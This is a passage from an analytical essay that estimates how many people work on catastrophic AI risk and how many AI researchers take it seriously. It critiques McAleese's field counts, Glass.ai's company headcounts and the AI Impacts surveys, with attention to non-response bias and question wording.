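| GiveWell curve | 1/*n*^0.375 | 1.46 times |
| Square root | 1/√*n* | 1.66 times |
| Logarithmic | 1/*n* | 2.75 times |

The value of the next worker might even have risen. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that there is less reason to expect diminishing returns from altruistic work than from firms in a market. A test for dangerous behaviour and a regulator who can act on the result each achieve little alone, so whoever supplies the second makes the first useful. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on a problem, but expects them to diminish in larger fields.

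The formula's result also depends on which effort one counts. Mosquito nets wear out after about two years, so the relevant figure is spending in each period. A malaria vaccine needs inventing only once, so the relevant figure is all the work ever done on it. If alignment is more like the vaccine, *n* should be the total person-years of work on it so far, not this year's staff. An average for the whole field also hides big differences within it. 80,000 Hours thinks that only tens of people work directly on preventing someone from using AI to seize power, so by its reasoning a newcomer would add far more there than in alignment.

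### The comparison with climate work

People who think the field is too small often compare it with work on climate change. The Office for National Statistics estimated that the United Kingdom had 690,900 green jobs in 2023, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs), which count part-time jobs as fractions of full-time ones. That is about 630 times the estimated 1,100 FTEs working on AI risk worldwide.

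However, the two figures count very different kinds of work. Green jobs include any work that helps to protect or restore the environment, so the total covers people who insulate houses, maintain wind turbines and recycle waste. Most of them apply existing methods and need no opinion about climate catastrophe to do their jobs. The 1,100 are mainly researchers, policy staff and campaigners. A better comparison would be with climate scientists and campaigners, who are a small part of the green workforce. The counterpart of a turbine technician might be an engineer who maintains the filters that stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon, and a count of safety organisations would miss many such people.

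80,000 Hours partly addresses this by deliberately leaving indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and accounting for it under solvability. Its example is ageing, where most progress against the causes probably comes from ordinary biomedical research. AI companies likewise have commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions. If ordinary product development solves part of the safety problem, doubling the number of specialists will achieve less than it otherwise would, and comparing the number of jobs alone doesn't account for this.

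80,000 Hours also compares the field with the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. This is a closer match, because both groups pursue their aim directly. The comparison makes the field look small for a global problem, but it does not show how many people would be enough. A reader of the 2023 estimate asked whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. Another commenter suggested a bare minimum of a few thousand, based on similar problems in the past. If so, 80,000 Hours' own estimate implies that the field may already have reached the minimum. History is a poor guide here, because the number of people needed has ranged from one for the law of gravitation to about 400,000 for the Apollo programme.

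### Neglected or judged unimportant

A field may also be small because informed people considered the problem and decided it did not deserve more work. The head count alone doesn't show whether this happened or the problem was overlooked. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that neglect is a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem "for bad reasons". It says few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing partly because many scientists think this is too hard, which may be a good reason.

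The same could be true of AI. In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 70% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, but most also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. The first result fits the neglect explanation, although people can easily want more safety research without being willing to do it themselves. The second suggests that some researchers may believe in the risk but not work on it because they doubt they could reduce it.

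Values may also matter. 80,000 Hours thinks that society greatly undervalues future generations, so it would expect too few people to work on preventing extinction even if every career paid the same. A researcher who gives less weight to future generations could agree about the probability of extinction and reasonably choose other work.

Informed people don't appear to agree on how large the risk is, even when they have examined the same argument. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked a selection of researchers to review his long report on AI systems that seek power. 80,000 Hours lists the probabilities that 12 reviewers gave for an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070. They ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with four below 1% and four above 10%. Carlsmith chose the reviewers, so we can't generalize from their answers to the whole field.

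Aschenbrenner was one of the four below 1%, at 0.5%. He may have changed his mind before he complained in 2023 that nobody was on the ball, but the complaint is consistent with his estimate, since a person can think that a 1-in-200 chance of catastrophe deserves the attention of more than 300 people.

Surveys could help separate the explanations by asking how much respondents have thought about the risk. If the field is small because informed people rejected the concern, those who have thought about it most, among researchers who don't work on safety, should give the lowest probabilities of catastrophe. If they give similar or higher ones, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

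Looking at who takes safety jobs would be a more direct test. If poor incentives keep worried researchers out, safety jobs with normal pay and prospects should attract people who were already worried and had no ties to existing safety organisations. If most researchers have dismissed the risk, the same jobs should attract mainly people from the existing network and people who want the salary. The growth from 400 to 1,100 fits both explanations, because the totals do not show what the newcomers believed before they moved.

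It would also help to ask researchers who considered a safety job and turned it down why they did so. If most mention pay, job security or the lack of a suitable post, neglect better explains why the field is small. If most say that the danger is remote or that the work would achieve nothing, the field is small because researchers judged the work not worth doing.

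## How many people work on catastrophic AI risk

The figure of 1,100 specialists comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an internet forum. McAleese had published a similar count in 2022. For the new one, he searched for organisations that work on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool. He estimated the number of full-time equivalent staff at each from its team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work, and called each estimate "an intuitive guess". He then added up the organisations that existed in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fitted a curve to the totals.

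He kept two lists. The technical list covers research on AI systems themselves, such as testing them for dangerous abilities or studying their inner workings (interpretability). The non-technical list covers policy, governance and advocacy.

| | 2022 count | September 2025 count | Fitted growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | 300 | 604 | 21% |
| Non-technical FTEs | 100 | 500 | about 30% |
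| Total | 400 | 1,104 | |

McAleese first published slightly different totals of 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, appeared twice in the technical list, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese replaced the two rows with one of 30 FTEs. He also raised the non-technical total by 11, so the combined total fell by only 9.

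### How fast the field has grown

At 21% growth a year, the number of technical specialists would double about every 3.6 years. If that rate has continued since September 2025, there are now about 740.

The growth rate is less reliable than the totals, because McAleese assumed that every organisation has always been the size it was in 2025, so growth in his data comes only from new organisations. Five of the technical groups date from 2016, including OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, so the total jumps from 56 in 2015 to 108 in 2016. A reader who was in the field at the time remembered at most 30 people doing such research in 2015. McAleese agreed that his figure was too high, and gave the example of Google DeepMind, which he credits with 30 safety staff from its founding in 2010.

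The same assumption affects the comparison between 2022 and 2025. Growth from 400 people to 1,100 is a factor of 2.75 in three years, or about 40% a year, much faster than either fitted rate. Part of the difference arises because the 2025 count includes organisations that existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier count. Organisations on the 2025 lists that were founded by 2022 account for about 680 FTEs. If the field had 680 FTEs in 2022, it has grown by a factor of only 1.6, or about 17% a year. That is probably too low, since some of those organisations must have hired people since 2022. The true factor is likely between 1.6 and 2.75. This matters for the neglectedness argument because slower growth means the value of an additional worker has fallen by less.

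The definition also widened. The 2022 count covered researchers, including people who study policy. The 2025 lists include 79 FTEs at organisations that McAleese classes as advocacy, such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

For non-technical staff, McAleese reports growth of about 30% a year but also says that a straight line fits the data well. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls as the field gets larger, and 30% can only be an average over the period. His one independent sign of growth is the number of researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, which rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 by 2025. However, people choose these labels themselves, and many who study AI governance have no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

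Another reader thought growth in technical FTEs was starting to slow. Organisations founded in 2023 account for 136 technical FTEs on the list, those founded in 2024 for 83, and those founded in the first nine months of 2025 for only 24. McAleese replied that the year was not over. New organisations are also small and hard to find, so the slowdown may not be real.

The number of safety researchers grew steadily from 2022 to 2025, but their share of all AI researchers may have shrunk. A reader pointed out that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years, and guessed that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year. If so, the number of capabilities researchers grew faster than the number of safety researchers.

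### Who is missing from the lists

The most important objection came from a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone who works on AI safety. Many academics work on it full-time in ordinary computer science departments without calling it AI safety. The lists also include some staff who do other work, but he expected the omissions to matter more. He said his own centre had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, while McAleese had listed 10.

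McAleese accepted the point. He gave the example of someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and splits her time between new alignment methods and ordinary performance tests. His lists do not include such a person.

The lists also include few Chinese groups. The technical list has only one, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 of the 604 FTEs. The non-technical list has four Chinese organisations, with 35 FTEs in total. The researcher from Berkeley named a Beijing group that was missing from both lists and describes its subject as AI safety and superalignment (the alignment of AI systems more capable than people). Such gaps are likely because McAleese relied on searches, team pages and LinkedIn, and few people in China use LinkedIn.

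A third reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 people did technical safety research in 2016, but by 2025 he put the 2016 figure above 100. The reader reasoned that if he keeps discovering people who had already been in the field for years, he is probably missing some now, and suggested that the true number was 50% to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. McAleese replied that he had added organisations, but that much of the revision came from a new assumption about their past size. In 2022 he had assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily. The new assumption raises the figures for past years without affecting the present total, so the reader's correction is probably too large.

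### Who should not be on them

Some non-technical organisations work mainly on other subjects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge has 25 FTEs on the list, but a staff member said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. The rest covers AI ethics and the humanities more broadly. He expected the same of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute with 15 FTEs on the list. McAleese said he had tried to guess the relevant fraction for each organisation but may have set some too high.

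The same doubt applies to two more entries. The AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs, is best known for work on harms that AI already causes and on the power of technology companies. The European AI Office, the largest non-technical entry with 50 FTEs, enforces a law that covers much more than catastrophic risk.

These doubts make little difference to the total. If only a quarter of the staff at all four organisations belonged on the list, which is a harsh assumption for the AI Office, the total would fall by about 79 FTEs, or 7%. The list could easily omit several times that many FTEs.

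### Safety staff at the AI companies

McAleese's figures for the large companies look especially low. He gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and Anthropic 40. He adds 10 non-technical FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but none for Anthropic, although Anthropic also has policy staff. He does not list xAI, Musk's AI company. The four companies have 105 FTEs in total on his lists.

Several readers found this surprising, and one thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 members. McAleese said he had looked at the companies' published research and counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He acknowledged that this could leave out many employees who work on safety some of the time.

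A newspaper columnist later obtained a much higher figure of 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote for Bloomberg that the people who work on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The full column, reprinted in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, describes how they were counted. The companies declined to give Olson staff numbers, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that collects business information from the web. It identified the 373 people by searching LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The four companies had more than 11,000 employees, so about 3% of their staff worked on safety.

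Glass.ai used a much wider definition than McAleese. Its count of 373 people included those who keep AI systems secure and those who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. It also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounty schemes, who are often outsiders paid for each flaw they report. Some of the people counted are not specialists in catastrophic risk, and some may not be employees.

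OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson her figures were too low, but none of them offered better ones. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. Anthropic said this "materially understates" how many of its people spend their working day reducing risks from advanced AI, because all its key teams do safety work. The companies have an obvious interest in a high number. Their refusal to publish the payroll data that would settle the question is a reason to treat their objection with some caution.

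Safety work at these companies is still hard to separate from other work. In 2025 the head of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was set up to track catastrophic risks from its models, left the post. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that, according to a spokesperson, several teams now shared the work, some on measuring capabilities and others on evaluations and safety measures. An outsider who searches LinkedIn for a preparedness team could miss most of the people involved. Fewer people may also be doing the work full-time, but job titles cannot show whether that is so.

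The 3% figure also needs some care because most employees of an AI company are not researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that in early March 2026 sales and related jobs made up 31% of open positions at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. These figures reflect hiring plans, and the companies' existing staff may be quite different. But if 2,200 of the 11,000 employees did research (an invented figure), the 373 safety staff would equal 17% of the number of researchers. That comparison would be more useful for understanding how the companies divide their technical effort than one that includes salespeople.

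A small team can also achieve a great deal. Olson notes that about a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did most of the work on protein folding for which its chief executive shared a Nobel Prize.

### Why the estimates differ

Glass.ai's figures can replace the company entries in McAleese's lists:

1,104 − 105 + 373 = 1,372

This gives about 1,370 people. The sum mixes two definitions, two units (FTEs and people) and two dates, since McAleese counted in September 2025 and Olson published in March 2026. Even so, it suggests that company staff alone cannot raise the estimate from 1,100 to several thousand. The total would be that high only if Glass.ai had missed most of the safety staff at the four companies or if there were many more specialists elsewhere.

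80,000 Hours believes that many more people work on catastrophic AI risk outside the organisations McAleese counted. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, published in February 2026, it defends its estimate of a few thousand people with the Berkeley researcher's point that McAleese included only organisations that call their work AI safety. It does not explain how it got from 1,100 to a few thousand, so the estimate is better read as an informed guess than as a second count.

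By one estimate from spring 2026, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in AI safety this year. Many of these training programmes are for people at the start of their careers, some last only a few weeks, and one person can attend several. MATS, one of the most selective, reports that about 80% of its earlier participants went on to work in AI safety, but the other programmes probably place a smaller share. If even half of this year's fellows found jobs in the field, they would roughly double McAleese's total within a year. So either the field is growing much faster than 21% a year, or most fellows will not find jobs in it.

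Counts based on published papers are higher still. Roytburg and Miller counted 20,690 people who helped write at least one of the conference papers they collected on AI safety or AI ethics. A doctoral student who contributed one experiment to a paper on biased image labels counts as much as someone who has studied alignment for ten years. The total is useful for measuring how many researchers have had some contact with these subjects, but most of them don't specialize in catastrophic risk.

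| Estimate | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese, 2022 | Full-time researchers, technical or policy | 400 FTEs |
| McAleese, 2025 | Staff at organisations focused on AI safety | 1,100 FTEs |
| Olson, 2026 | Anyone in safety-related work at four companies | 373 people |
| The 2025 lists with Olson's company figures | Both of the groups above | 1,370 people |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Anyone focused on the main risks from AGI, wherever they work | a few thousand |
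| Roytburg and Miller, 2025 | Anyone with a conference paper on AI safety or ethics | 20,690 people |

The number of specialists is therefore probably between 1,000 and 3,000. The lower figure is close to McAleese's total after reducing the counts for the broad institutes. The upper figure allows for a large number of academics and company staff who do not use the label, although nobody has counted them. Either figure is far more than a handful, but even 3,000 people would be a small fraction of those who work in AI.

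### The largest employers

The ten largest entries on the technical list account for 287 of the 604 active FTEs, or just under half, and the other 56 groups account for the rest.

| Entry on the technical list | What it does | FTEs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests AI models for the British government | 50 | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | Develops AI models | 40 | 6.6% |
| METR | Measures what AI systems can do on their own | 31 | 5.1% |
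| Google DeepMind | Develops AI models | 30 | 5.0% |
| Apart Research | Runs research competitions and fellowships | 30 | 5.0% |
| Goodfire | Sells tools for studying the inside of AI models | 29 | 4.8% |
| MATS | Trains new researchers | 20 | 3.3% |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | Does university research | 20 | 3.3% |
| Apollo Research | Tests AI models for deceptive behaviour | 19 | 3.1% |
| Constellation | Runs a shared research centre in Berkeley | 18 | 3.0% |

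The two largest organisations on the list together have only 15% of the people. Some people may be counted twice, because MATS trains people who then work elsewhere and Constellation provides offices for staff of other organisations.

Staff are less concentrated across the whole field. The ten largest employers have about 35% of all FTEs, after combining the entries of organisations that appear on both lists. The largest, the UK AI Security Institute, has 75 technical and non-technical FTEs, or about 7% of the total.

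These shares depend heavily on the company figures, which are the least certain part of the data. On McAleese's count, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI employ fewer than 10% of all specialists. With Glass.ai's figures, they employ 27%, and the share of the ten largest employers rises from 35% to about 46%. Anthropic would then have 119 of 1,372 people, more than the UK institute. If Anthropic is right that it has many more safety staff than that, the field is even more concentrated. Including the unknown number of uncounted academics would lower these shares.

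The lists also help show whether the field still consists mainly of the group that founded it. They include four government bodies: the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and ARIA, a British research funding agency. Together these account for 136 FTEs, or about 12% of the total. McAleese dates all four entries to 2023 or 2024, so governments employed none of the specialists on his lists before then. The four large companies and Meta employ another 110 by his figures, or 378 if Glass.ai's estimate is more accurate. Governments and large AI companies therefore employ between about a fifth and more than a third of the specialists.

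This is evidence that the field doesn't depend entirely on a few charitable donors. It is weaker evidence that the concern doesn't come from a single network, because a government institute can hire people who trained at the older organisations.

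## What surveys of AI researchers show

Staff lists cover the people who work on catastrophic AI risk, but surveys are needed to learn how many other AI researchers take it seriously. Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. The team wrote to every author it could find who had recently published at leading AI venues, rather than picking experts by reputation as Etzioni's 2016 poll of AAAI fellows did. In 2016 and 2022 those venues were two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal.

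### Four rounds of one survey

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Chance that the long-run effect of machines better than people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Probability of AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | – |
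| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same as 2022 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Same as 2022 | 10% | 18.3% |

The respondent totals come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 median. AI Impacts also repeated the 2016 question in 2022 and 2023, and the median was 5% both times. In each round, the team randomly divided respondents among several versions of the question, so only some saw the exact one in the table. In 2023, 1,321 people answered that version.

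AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026. According to Portfolio, it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The figures are old, but the alarm of summer 2026 cannot have influenced them, because the respondents answered more than a year before that year's resignation, open letters and security incidents.

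The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably moved much less. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people near the middle change their answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. In 2024 the figure was 51% for the three extinction versions combined. The mean rose by only two percentage points. The two surveys also sampled authors from different years, and a smaller proportion replied in 2024, so part of even this rise may come from a change in who answered.

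Respondents disagreed widely about the size of the risk. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the 2024 round a quarter put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That conclusion is fair if the question is how large the risk is. The disagreement matters less for counting concerned researchers, because about three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, and few people would call a 1% chance of losing the human future negligible.

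### How the wording affects the answers

In 2023, the extinction question had three versions that differed by a few words. The median answer was 5% for the general version in the table and for the version that added "within the next 100 years". It was 10% for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction by AI from any cause. The group's answers are therefore inconsistent, perhaps because a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version of the question.

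Answers about dates were even less consistent. In 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. The two events sound similar, but the answers are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the team could not fully explain the gap. This is a reason to treat the risk figures as equally rough.

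In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace concedes that the experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". She also says it is unclear how respondents split the probability between literal extinction and permanent disempowerment. Some described in the comments outcomes in which people survive, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. A headline that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction therefore overstates the result.

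Also, people who write "5%" may not mean anything like one in twenty. Joshua Blake, commenting on the 2023 results, suspected that many used it to mean "small chance, don't know". In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group of respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

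Grace replies that, as far as she knows, nobody has repeated that result. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 25% or 50%, which are hard to read as meaning "almost never". Her answer is convincing for the upper half of the distribution but less so for people who wrote 1% or 5%. This is a reason to measure concern by how many researchers answered at least 10% rather than by the median.

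A question that didn't ask for probabilities supports that choice. In 2024 AI Impacts also listed possible developments over the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. 46% of respondents said a very powerful AI with badly set goals deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 43% said the same of an AI that causes a catastrophe. Those shares are close to the 51% who gave at least a 10% probability. The comparison is loose because the periods and scenarios differ, but it suggests that the 51% is not just a product of asking for a percentage.

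Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' charge that the framing of the questions and AI Impacts' ties to effective altruism inflated the risk estimates. The order of the questions gives this only limited support. Half of the 2023 respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction, and the direct questions about extinction came near the end. Grace says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders. That is a weak defence, since a shared outlook can shape the choice of questions even when nobody is trying to please funders. The published wording and the several versions are better protection against bias, because outsiders can check them.

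### The people who did not reply

The most serious objection to the AI Impacts figures is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. The 2023 team emailed 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). About 85% of the people at the working addresses did not take part, and in 2024 about 90% did not.

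In the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader who had run surveys argued at length that researchers who find the risk far-fetched are less likely to open such a survey and would have answered differently if they had. Leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%. A computer science professor whom the reader trusted, and who was sympathetic to the concern, had said the results did not match what colleagues said in conversation.

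Few surveys of busy professionals would meet the medical journals' standard. Grace cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for mailing lists as long as hers was about 10%. Her rate is therefore normal, but a survey with a normal rate can still have a large bias. To detect it, one has to look for signs that researchers' opinions about the risk affected whether they answered.

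The effect was probably small. Most people who received the 2023 invitation could not have known that the survey asked about extinction, because the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Few people seem to have left after finding out. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Grace calculated that the median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped questions had been the least worried people in the sample.

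Some people would have recognised Grace's name or her organisation. In 2022 she sent some invitations with no logos and others with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts. Before any reminders went out, each version had a response rate of 8% to 9%. She says this was not a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

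Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject, who are very unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey because they were worried about AI. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% chose the highest answer, "a great deal", and that group should include nearly all the safety specialists. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning the topic had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

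This deals well with the bias that arises when worried people rush to take part. It deals less well with the bias that arises when people who think the subject is silly stay away, because someone can dismiss a topic after hardly thinking about it. Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because of their views, and in 2024 she gave people a link to explain why they had declined. Of the dozen who used it, two mentioned the effects they expected the research to have, such as drawing attention away from "systemic problems". Twelve people out of many thousands are too few to show how common such refusals are.

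The result also makes it harder to rely on these researchers' judgment. If people who have barely considered the question give much the same answers as the others, many of the figures must be first impressions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defended the survey in the same discussion, thought this was a bigger problem than non-response. In his view, typical machine-learning researchers have not thought seriously about the effects of AI, and their "intuitive reaction" is that a range of bad outcomes is plausible.

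People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. If the field of AI safety were small because informed researchers had examined the risk and rejected it, we would expect them to give lower probabilities. The comparison is imperfect because this group includes safety specialists, who already take the risk seriously. But there are too few specialists to hide widespread rejection among the rest of the group.

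If a small, connected group produced the concern, the concern should also fade as surveys reach people further from that group. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023, and the median probability stayed at 5%. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia, far from the institutes in Oxford and Berkeley, gave higher probabilities than the rest. They took part at 84% of the average rate, so a balanced sample would probably have shown slightly more concern. Women replied at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports mostly similar response rates among other groups.

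*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of the AI Impacts question to a self-selected group, the audience of a public event at Harvard University. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean of 16.2%. The comparison is rough because the audience were not all AI researchers and the wording differed slightly. Still, if worried people had been heavily overrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, its figures should be closer to those from Harvard.

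The case against a large bias is somewhat weaker for the 51% than for the earlier figures, because nearly all of this evidence comes from 2023 or earlier. By December 2024, newspapers around the world had covered the survey, so more of the people invited may have guessed what was in it. Four respondents mentioned Grace by her first name in their comments that year. The response rate was also the lowest of the four rounds.

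Paying more might not have raised the response rate. The reader who criticised the 2023 round suggested inviting only 4,000 people and offering them 100 dollars each. Grace replied that she had tried 100 dollars the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". She would still like to pay a few people much more than the usual 50 dollars, to see whether reluctant respondents hold different views.

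### How large the bias would have to be

Christiano asked the critics to put a number on their suspicion. Suppose researchers who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe are *r* times as likely to reply as those who give less. If *s* is their share among respondents, then:

share among all invited authors = *s* / (*s* + *r* × (1 − *s*))

He applied this reasoning to the roughly 40% of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023. If *r* were 3, the true share would be about 20%. He thought even a factor of 2 was implausible, given how vague the invitation was. Response rates differed by a factor of at most about 1.5 between known groups, such as academics and industry researchers. The formula gives the following results for the 51% from 2024.

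| Likelihood of a reply from concerned researchers, compared with others | Share of all invited authors who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 61% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| 2 times as likely | 34% |
| 3 times as likely | 26% |
| 10 times as likely | 9% |

If the selection effect were as strong as those AI Impacts has observed between groups, about 40% to 60% of the authors would be above the 10% line. If it were twice as strong as the largest of those, about a quarter would be.

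It is also possible to work out an absolute minimum. In 2024, 1,489 people answered one of the three extinction questions, and 51% of them, or about 760, gave at least 10%. Assume that every single person who did not reply would have given less:

760 / 19,874 = 3.8%

If no non-respondents were concerned, about 4% of the invited authors would be. That would mean every concerned author answered the survey while more than nine in ten of the others ignored it, which is not credible. The 4% figure is useful only as a lower bound that does not depend on anyone's judgment about bias. The upper bound, if every non-respondent were concerned, is about 96%.

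Even the minimum of 760 concerned researchers is higher than the 604 technical specialists on McAleese's 2025 list, though lower than his total of 1,104, which includes policy staff and campaigners. Some of the 760 must be specialists too. Answers to the 2023 question about prior thought suggest that at most a tenth of the respondents were specialists. Even if all of those specialists gave a high probability, that would leave about 600 concerned researchers who work on something else. The survey reached only people who published at six venues in a single year, so concerned researchers who published elsewhere, or not at all, would add to the number.

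If giving catastrophe a 1% chance is enough to count as concerned, the minimum rises to about 1,100 people, or nearly 6%. These minimum figures are all consistent with LeCun's claim that "very few" of his colleagues believed in doomsday, since 4% would be very few. His claim is wrong only if the bias is smaller than the extreme case assumes, which the evidence from 2023 makes very likely. A reasonable estimate is that between a quarter and a half of researchers who publish at these venues would give a catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

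That estimate does not cover all AI researchers. The sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, and it leaves out engineers who build AI products but don't write papers.

### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only about 3% named existential risk as their greatest concern. AI Impacts runs a rival survey and so has a reason to find fault with this one, but some of its criticisms are factual. The response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues also left out about 20% of the completed questionnaires. Grace criticizes them for this, although her own team at AI Impacts removed 23% of the replies it received in 2024 because it judged that those people should not have been invited.

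Respondents gave their main worry in one survey and a probability in the other, so better methods would probably not have closed the gap between the two results. More of the AI Impacts respondents were also concerned about other dangers than about an AI-caused catastrophe. In 2024, 83% thought that false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The share was between 69% and 72% for authoritarian control, inequality, and dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses. It was 46% for badly directed AI and 43% for AI-caused catastrophe. If Grace had asked respondents for their single greatest worry, quite possibly only a small minority would have chosen extinction.

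Someone who really believed in a 10% chance that humanity would die out or lose its future might be expected to name that risk before deepfakes, yet few researchers do. They may give the 10% figure when asked and then forget it. Or they may place the danger far in the future, think that others are better placed to deal with it, or care more about harm they can already see. Asking the same people both questions would help to tell these explanations apart.

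The 3% figure is a poor measure of how many researchers are concerned, because many could see a real chance of catastrophe without wanting it to dominate the discussion. It better measures how many rank existential risk first, and is consistent with the small number who work on it. It also supports O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint that public debate gives extinction more prominence than most researchers would.

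### Experts outside the AI Impacts sample

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts that used a threshold of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars, also differs from these surveys in its method. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Its three rounds took place in late 2025.

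NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reported that participants gave the highest probability, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21%, then the concentration of power at 18%, an AI arms race at 16.6% and false information at 12.8%.

These percentages look higher than those from AI Impacts and cover only five years, but they are for much smaller disasters, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

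The risks can't be combined into a single probability of catastrophe, because the categories overlap heavily. A single attack on a power grid, for example, could involve dangerous capabilities, a weapon and a reckless race between companies. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks above 10%. Treating those 18 as independent would give at most a 15% chance (0.9^18) of avoiding all of them, and so at least an 85% chance of some catastrophe before the end of 2030. The study shows that a large group of experts thinks many kinds of serious damage are possible within a few years. The AI Impacts survey is still the better source for how many experts fear the end of humanity.

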